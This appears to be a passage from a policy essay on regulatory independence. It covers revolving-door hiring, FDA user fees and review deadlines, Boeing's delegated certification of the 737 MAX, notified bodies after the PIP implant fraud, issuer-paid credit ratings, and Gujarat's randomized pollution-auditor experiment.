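The patent and SEC studies disagree partly because the employers want different things. A defence firm earns its fees in contested cases, so a lawyer who has beaten other defence firms in court is an attractive recruit. That lawyer's strictness also does the defence firm little harm, because its client pays the penalty. A patent firm is paid to obtain patents, so an examiner who keeps refusing them makes its work harder. The firm's name and address appear next to the examiner's name on the cover sheet of the examiner's decisions.

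How easily others can see good work also matters. Trial lawyers work in public, against an opponent who will exploit any mistake. Patent examiners mostly decide alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval as largely a "rubber stamp". An examiner who grants a weak patent is unlikely to suffer for it. Drug and aircraft reviewers seem more like patent examiners when one person has wide discretion, and more like trial lawyers when colleagues and outside experts examine their reasoning.

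The studies also made different comparisons. The SEC study related lawyers' careers to the results of their cases, while the patent study compared how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. An official can be stricter on average and still favour one company. A hypothetical examiner decides 100 applications, five of them from a future employer. If the examiner is 2 percentage points stricter than colleagues on the other 95 and 10 points more lenient on those five, the average is still 1.4 points stricter, so a study of averages would miss the favouritism.

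In the patent data, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, excluding patents for the departing examiners' future or prospective employers. One interpretation is that these examiners made better decisions except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention a similar pattern among analysts who rate companies' debt. Two studies found that analysts gave slightly higher ratings to firms they later joined, and one also found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

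If this is right, a ban on later jobs could drive away some of the best reviewers while preventing favouritism in only a small share of their cases. It may be better to find those cases. An agency could look back at a departing official's decisions on the new employer's applications, or have a second reviewer who isn't hoping for a job at the same firm check them before they take effect.

### Finding enough experts

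Strict bans on later jobs do more harm where the official's skills are useful mainly to the regulated industry. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years. Those who leave can expect at least $100,000 as patent agents in most large cities, or up to $160,000 to start if they have a law degree. They therefore warn that their results do not by themselves justify a waiting period. Some talented people would never join the patent office if they could not use their experience later, and those who did join might work less hard.

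Higher pay is the most direct remedy. If a four-year ban costs a departing examiner $50,000 a year in lost earnings, and examiners who leave do so after about four years, the office would have to pay them about $50,000 more a year to make up for the ban. It can't tell in advance who will leave, so it would have to raise pay for all of its roughly 8,400 examiners, at a cost of about $420 million a year. Raises cost much less for a small board. New Jersey's raise for four casino commissioners cost $168,000 a year. O'Hern testified that part-time service had made it hard for the governor to recruit good people.

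A reviewer has less reason to think about which company might hire them next if the agency offers a long career, with senior technical posts, good pay and a pension. But staff who stay for decades may lose touch with new technology, and if the agency rotates them among the companies they review to prevent the collusion Tirole describes, each will know less about any one company. Agencies can also recruit people near the end of their careers, as New Jersey proposed to do with retired judges.

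With a paid waiting period, the agency keeps paying former officials while they are barred from working for applicants. This can cost less than a general raise because only people who leave receive it. If ten of an agency's 100 reviewers leave each year, paying each of those ten a year's salary of $150,000 would cost $1.5 million, while a $30,000 raise for all 100 would cost $3 million. The agency could save more by paying only those who turn down an offer from an applicant, but officials would then have a reason to seek such offers before leaving.

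## Fees, levies and taxpayers' money

Higher pay for reviewers has to come out of somebody's budget, and whoever supplies the money may be able to threaten to withhold it.

### Four ways to pay an approval body

| Source of money | Who can threaten to withhold it | When |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Legislators and the head of government | At each budget, usually every year |
| Fee per application | The applicant, by not applying or by going to a rival body | Before each application |
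| Compulsory levy on the industry | Legislators or ministers who control the levy | When they renew or revise it |
| Voluntary contributions | Any contributor | At any time |

With general taxation, no applicant pays the body directly, but a firm with friends in the legislature can still threaten its budget.

Application fees give applicants more leverage when they can seek approval elsewhere. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States needs the FDA's approval, so it can withhold the fee only by delaying or dropping the product. A client of a credit-rating firm or private certifier can switch to a competitor.

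Under a compulsory levy, like the one English football clubs pay to their regulator, a firm cannot lawfully stop paying because it dislikes a decision, though the industry can still campaign for a lower rate. Voluntary contributions protect a regulator's independence least, because a contributor can withdraw without giving a reason. This is a problem for any AI standards body that relies on voluntary funding from the laboratories.

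### What drug companies pay

Company fees and taxpayers' money both fund the American drug-review system. Critics had complained for two decades that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews.

Companies pay a fee for certain applications and a program fee for certain approved products, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* gives the listed application fee in 1993 as $100,000. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives that year's fees as $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 for the program fee.

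In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The base fee revenue for fiscal year 2027 is $1.515 billion before adjustments, more than four times the 2008 figure of roughly $340 million, without adjusting for inflation. Taxes still pay for part of the work, and the FDA must meet legal conditions each year before it can collect and spend the fees.

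One application fee is about 0.3% of the base revenue. A company paying the program fee on 40 products would contribute about $16.7 million a year, or 1.1% of that revenue.

An extra approval should add little to the FDA's budget, even though the program fee applies only to approved products. The FDA starts from a revenue target and works out the rates needed to reach it, so an extra approval should mostly lower later rates for everyone. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains that the FDA calculates the application fee using the average number of fee-paying applications over ten years.

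### Renegotiation every five years

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates the fees and a set of performance goals with the industry, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes. In 2008, for example, its goal was to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

The FDA's current authority to collect drug user fees expires on 30 September 2027. Its *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 renewal sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other stakeholders. Minutes of one March session (FDA, 2026) name seven industry negotiators, including employees of Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer. Other minutes record the FDA and industry revising draft goals until they agreed on the wording.

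Consumer groups saw an overview of the proposed agreement on 20 April 2026. According to the FDA (2026), they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. A month later, the FDA told them the negotiations had closed (FDA, 2026). Companies helped write the goals, while consumer groups mostly commented on them. The number of meetings is a cruder measure of influence, since many of the industry sessions dealt with technical details.

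The industry also won a concession on fees. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in humans overseas. After talks, this became a discount of about $2 million for companies that run those first trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The dispute was about where companies run trials, so it does not show that they could bargain over the safety of a particular drug.

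The FDA published the draft agreement in August 2026 and invited comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Two of the draft's provisions affect how the FDA decides:

- The FDA could extend the deadline for a review once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Reviewers with unresolved doubts would then have an alternative to a rushed decision.
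- An outside contractor would study first reviews and recommend ways to reduce missed deadlines, extensions and "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve an application as it stands. Better communication could prevent some of these refusals by helping companies to fix problems earlier. But a reviewer might also take the goal as a reason to refuse less often.

When a renewal date approaches, all of the programme's money is in doubt at once. In 2022 Congress did not renew the fees until late September. The FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay quickly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. The new draft would lower the maximum reserve, leaving the agency less able to withstand another delay.

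### Money and deadlines

Fees and deadlines for drug reviews were introduced together in 1992, so comparing reviews before and after that year cannot separate their effects. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than its source, which suggests that taxpayer funding could have achieved much of the same speed.

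*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studies the deadlines using the approval dates of 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the 1992 agreement, the agency had to decide nine out of ten applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. After missing a deadline, it had less reason to hurry, because that application could no longer count towards the goal.

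If the deadlines affected decisions, approvals should bunch just before them and move when they moved. The deadline for a standard application was 12 months until 1997, when Congress passed a law that brought a ten-month deadline. For each month of review, the study estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review, relative to a baseline of 1. Under the 12-month deadline, the figure was 11.7 in month 12 and 1.5 in month 14. In month ten it was 0.4, but it rose to 7.8 after month ten became the deadline.

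The analysis controlled for staff numbers, so extra reviewers are unlikely to explain this shift. The drop after month ten was less clear and was not statistically significant compared with the next two months. Still, the overall pattern is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs.

### The dispute over safety

It is harder to establish whether drugs approved close to a deadline were also less safe. In *The New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved near their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They found that 14% of the first group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with 3% of the second.

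The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx near a deadline, and the drug left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

The FDA also said it could not reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, the drugs approved at other times would be a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

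Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black box warnings, but said many warnings were also missing from the FDA's own records. He released his data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so four or five missing warnings could have changed the result considerably. But the gap narrowed by only one percentage point. The 88 drugs were 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined approvals near a deadline differently.

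The 2012 study tested the safety claim again on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Riskier drugs might reach the deadline more often because difficult cases take longer, so Carpenter and colleagues also compared the drugs approved just before a deadline with ones that the FDA had approved before 1992 after reviews of similar length. The results still supported their conclusion.

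In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study had left out obvious alternative explanations and that its data contained clear errors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the original study in 2008, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

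Evidence from outside this dispute gives Carpenter's side some support. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that no formal quota or financial incentive explained the timing. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths. It therefore seems plausible that deadlines make approvals less safe, though the size of the effect at the FDA remains uncertain. Replacing fees with taxes might then do little for safety if the same deadlines stayed in place.

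### Too little money is also a risk

The main argument for fees is that they pay for reviewers whom Congress might not otherwise fund. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 staff in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Olson credits the fee programme with speeding up review by 50%, which let patients get important new drugs sooner and companies sell them for longer under patent. Fees also move the cost from taxpayers to the companies that profit from approvals.

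BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association that helps negotiate the fees, argues that the fees add to public funding without changing safety standards. This is broadly consistent with the 2003 finding on staff, although the association has an interest in defending the system.

An agency with too few staff also depends on applicants, because it cannot check their claims. The approvals for BP's well suggest that public money alone does not prevent this. If losing staff slows reviews as much as adding staff sped them up, losing 100 reviewers would add 3.3 months to each review. Companies and patients would then press harder for shortcuts.

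Cuts in public money can also increase an agency's reliance on industry. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed cutting the FDA's funding by $854 million and recovering the money from drug and device makers (Medical Xpress, 2017). The proposal met resistance in Congress. Anyone who wants to abolish the drug fees would have to find about $1.5 billion a year in taxes and persuade each new Congress to keep paying it.

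### Weakening the tie between payer and decision

Several features make it harder for a payer to use its money to influence a decision:

- **A levy set by law.** The agency does not have to ask each firm for money, and a firm cannot bargain over its own rate.
- **Payment whatever the outcome.** The agency keeps the same fee if it approves, refuses or asks for another study. Payment before the review also prevents an applicant from holding the money back while it waits for an answer.
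- **Multi-year budgets.** One unpopular decision is less likely to lead to an immediate cut. A reserve helps if renewal is late, and staggering the renewal date away from major decisions would help too.
- **No industry role in setting goals.** Firms can point out needless delays in a public consultation, but the agency or the legislature decides what counts as good performance.

The American system is weakest on the last of these. In POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, Carpenter called it "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda". Critics quoted there said the negotiations emphasised speed and gave little attention to problems such as misleading advertisements. Congress could end the private negotiations and keep the fees.

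### One payer among 500, or among five

These features protect an agency less when only a few firms pay. Suppose an approval body has 500 staff and raises its $100 million budget by charging every firm the same levy. With 500 firms, each pays $200,000, or 0.2% of the budget, which covers one member of staff. With five firms, each pays $20 million, or 20%, which covers 100 staff.

If one of the 500 firms closes or moves abroad, the body can replace the lost money by charging each of the others about $400 more. If one of the five leaves, each of the remaining four has to pay another $5 million. The four would probably resist, and they can organise a campaign against the levy much more easily than 499 firms can.

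A large payer does not automatically get favourable decisions. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested capture against other explanations on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They found that familiarity and early entry accounted for most of the large firms' advantage. But most of those years came before the fees, so the study is weak evidence about an agency that could lose a fifth of its income if one firm left.

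A large reserve or a substantial share of tax money would protect a body with five payers better than the levy alone. A reserve equal to one year's spending, $100 million in this example, would cover the loss of one firm's payments for five years.

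## Checks made by the applicant's staff or by certifiers it hires

An approval body with secure funding still needs someone to examine the product. Many bodies leave much of this work to the applicant's own employees, or to an outside company that the applicant chooses and pays. Either way, the checkers depend on the applicant for income, even if the approval body does not.

### How the FAA shares its work with Boeing

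Delegated certification is a regulator's grant of authority to a firm's own staff, or to a private body, to make findings on its behalf. For a new Boeing airliner, the process works roughly like this:

1. Boeing applies for a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of a design. It proposes how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which of these plans to review itself and which to leave to a special unit inside Boeing.
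3. Engineers in the unit, whom Boeing employs and pays, examine Boeing's tests and analyses. On the delegated items, they decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.
4. The FAA issues the certificate, relying on their findings as well as its own.

The FAA can take back a delegated item, but it first has to know that the item deserves its attention.

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a much older aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA certified it on 8 March 2017 by amending the existing 737 certificate. By then the agency had left most of the certification plans to Boeing's unit, including the safety assessment of new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

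A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed less than five months later, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. In Boeing's first design, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that crashed, a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

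Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the group responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing also asked the training group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the group agreed. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training group about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

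According to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the process contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA had delegated the assessment of MCAS, which some of its own engineers understood only in an earlier, weaker version.

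### Pressure on the people in the middle

Some of Boeing's engineers had to represent the FAA while working for Boeing. In a November 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The conflict could also affect what the employees who represented the FAA passed on to it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of these employees knew about the test, but Boeing did not tell the agency.

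In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed the plane's accidents on faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Airline Weekly reported in *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

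Other investigators, however, reached similar conclusions. In 2021 the Department of Transportation Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The Inspector General acknowledged that the FAA had taken steps against undue pressure in Boeing's unit, but doubted that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems there. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. Those tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

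### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but added several limits:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's, instead of leaving the choice to the company.
- Managers at makers of large airliners face civil penalties if they interfere with members of the unit.
- Applicants must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input.
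- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including those about how pilots will react.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through members' pay and furlough rankings. A member who fears a smaller raise has a weaker version of the problem that baseball's Fay Vincent had with the owners.

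The FAA also took back some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which each aircraft needs before delivery. In November 2019, the FAA decided to issue all certificates for MAX aircraft itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after production defects. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. In both 2022 and 2025, the FAA renewed the unit's overall authority for three years.

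Having FAA and Boeing inspectors work alternating weeks could help the FAA check Boeing's inspectors. The same factories build the aircraft in both weeks, so the two groups should find similar numbers of defects. If the FAA's inspectors find many more, Boeing's are probably missing some. The comparison is imperfect because Boeing knows the schedule in advance and could take more care during the FAA's weeks.

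### PIP and the certifier it hired

An outside certifier does not work for the applicant's managers, but it can still lose the applicant as a client. In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system for breast implants. For years, PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone covered by its certificate, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later convicted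 PIP's founder and several managers.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP was by then insolvent (Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017)). German courts at first found that TÜV had not breached its duties (CMS's *PIP-case* (2017)). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what those duties were.

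In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the EU court ruled in February 2017 that the role of a certifier, or "notified body", is to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017). It also ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

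A German court ruled against Schmitt that June. In a different case in 2020, the same court accepted that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until a Paris appeal court held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The PIP case is evidence that announced visits cannot catch a firm that is willing to hide things, since PIP could buy industrial silicone and still pass an audit of its paperwork. It is weak evidence that fees corrupt certifiers, because PIP also deceived TÜV Rheinland, and nobody proved that TÜV Rheinland had ignored the fraud to keep a client.

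The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, addresses this weakness. Notified bodies must make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples. No lead auditor may audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers must also disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, which makes it harder to secretly try one certifier after another.

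One visit in five years is still not much. If a certifier makes only that visit, on a random date, a firm that cheats for three of the five years has a 40% chance of not being visited while it cheats. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

### Credit ratings before and after the issuer paid

A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds usually needs a rating of how likely it is to repay. Rating firms once sold these ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

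Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P followed Moody's in charging issuers instead of investors. Because the bonds were the same, differences between borrowers could not explain the result. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after it switched. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrower was less creditworthy.

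This is good evidence that the source of payment affected ratings, but not that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) comes closer to testing accuracy. Mählmann found that companies with longer relationships with a rating firm got better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often.

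Charging investors creates a different conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that clients' holdings bias the ratings they pay for. PPI, an American think tank, defends charging issuers partly because higher-rated securities defaulted less often even around the 2008 financial crisis. That record doesn't rule out inflated ratings, since a rating firm could raise every rating by the same amount and still rank borrowers correctly.

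A certifier's main reason to be strict is its reputation. In a hypothetical example, a certifier has 100 clients and expects to earn $500,000 from each over the coming years. Refusing one client costs it $500,000, while a scandal would cost it all 100 clients, or $50 million. Giving in to the client pays only if the chance of a scandal is below 1%. But if one client provides half of the $50 million, refusing that client costs $25 million, and giving in pays if the chance of a scandal is below 50%.

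In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop issuers of certain complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages, from choosing who first rated them. The proposal, by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, would have let a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission assign the rating firm. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, ordered a study of the idea instead. The commission published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system. Critics worried that rating firms with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, though a board could give more work to the most accurate firms.

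### How Gujarat's polluters bought good reports

Economists tested a similar idea in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual system, in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

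Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results. This was despite rules that looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose certification.

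The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, whatever they reported. Research funders supplied the money.
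- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks, repeating 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings usually vary. If an auditor reported 140 units, the backcheck reading was 200 and the standard deviation was 60, the score for that pollutant would be −1. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results.

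Errors in opposite directions can cancel out under this formula, which seems sensible because pollution varies from day to day and an honest auditor will sometimes read too high or too low. An auditor who always reads too low will still get a bad score.

### What the backchecks found

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the backchecks found that 41% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the backchecks found readings in that range at 19%.

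The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. If plants had been aiming to finish just under the limit to save money on cleaning up, the backchecks would have clustered there too, but they did not.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

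Duflo and colleagues tested whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors by looking at audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, which 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant met the limit when working under the new system. Comparing these firms' reports with backchecks gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. It still seems likely that incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, because firms reported differently depending on who had hired them.

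### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

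The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but not by enough to comply, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, since the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from more honest reports. The board ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

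The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers reduced the influence of the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that these readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The new system cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought estimated benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. These tentative figures rest on strong assumptions about the value of reducing pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

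### Which parts mattered

Random assignment, fixed pay and backchecks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts:

- When pay for accuracy began in the second year, auditors' pollution readings under the new system suddenly rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. No random draw decided who got this pay, so something else could have changed at the same time.
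- Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their plants had recently had a backcheck. They may have realised that someone could now catch them.

Higher fees, backchecks and random assignment probably depend on each other. Without monitoring, auditors who are paid more can keep the money and still invent their readings. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with backchecks. Random assignment alone does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

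Even a modest rate of backchecks can put an auditor who lies often at serious risk of being caught. If each reading has a 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies one reading will probably escape, but if they falsify ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one is backchecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

In a blog post, gulzar05 (2015) objects that nobody needed a long, expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the polluters choose and pay, and calls the old system a very bad baseline. The point about the baseline is fair, because the effect would probably be smaller in a market with better auditors. But the result was not so obvious that regulators had acted on it. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly, although gulzar05 says that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building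 works.

### What Gujarat adopted

The pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012, and introduced the new scheme in January 2015 after the state's High Court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. But in 2019 the board was still reviewing reports itself instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the study. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain it.

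Gujarat therefore adopted a version the experiment had not tested. Without backchecks, a plant can still pay its randomly assigned auditor in secret, and the board is unlikely to find out.

India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, now require random assignment too (rule 13). They also bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the projects they audit. But there may be a gap, because rule 3 also lists audits that the project's owner assigns, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

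In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council to certify and monitor the auditors for five years, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council belongs to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, according to The Week's *National Productivity Council to act as designated agency for environment audit* (2026), so the auditors' overseer is part of a ministry that promotes business. In late May 2026 the council said on its website that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

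### When delegation is defensible

The case for delegation rests on knowledge, capacity and speed. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider can, and they can review a test as soon as it finishes instead of waiting for an official. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. Without that kind of budget, a regulator that doesn't delegate may have a long queue or overworked officials doing superficial reviews.

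But delegation also makes it easier for a regulator to neglect its own expertise. The Inspector General found that the FAA was still short of engineering resources after the crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). An agency with that shortage may be unable to tell which findings it should have made itself rather than delegated.

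Delegation is easiest to defend for routine findings that someone else can repeat, such as whether a standard part survives a certain load. MCAS was a poor candidate because it was new, its safety depended on guesses about how pilots would react, and a mistake could kill hundreds of people. The regulator should make findings like that itself. It also needs to be told about every important change to a design after its first review, since the version of MCAS on the planes that crashed was not the one that some FAA engineers had studied.

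The regulator needs enough skilled staff to repeat a sample of the findings it delegates, without warning. Employees who make findings for the regulator need a direct way to report problems to it, and managers responsible for the product's schedule should not decide those employees' pay or whether they keep their jobs.

A regulator has more options with outside certifiers, because it can assign them and set their fees. This is harder when only a few companies understand the product, or when a certifier needs years to learn about it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. For example, a certifier could keep the same client for three years, and the client could not dismiss it, nor could either side extend the arrangement.

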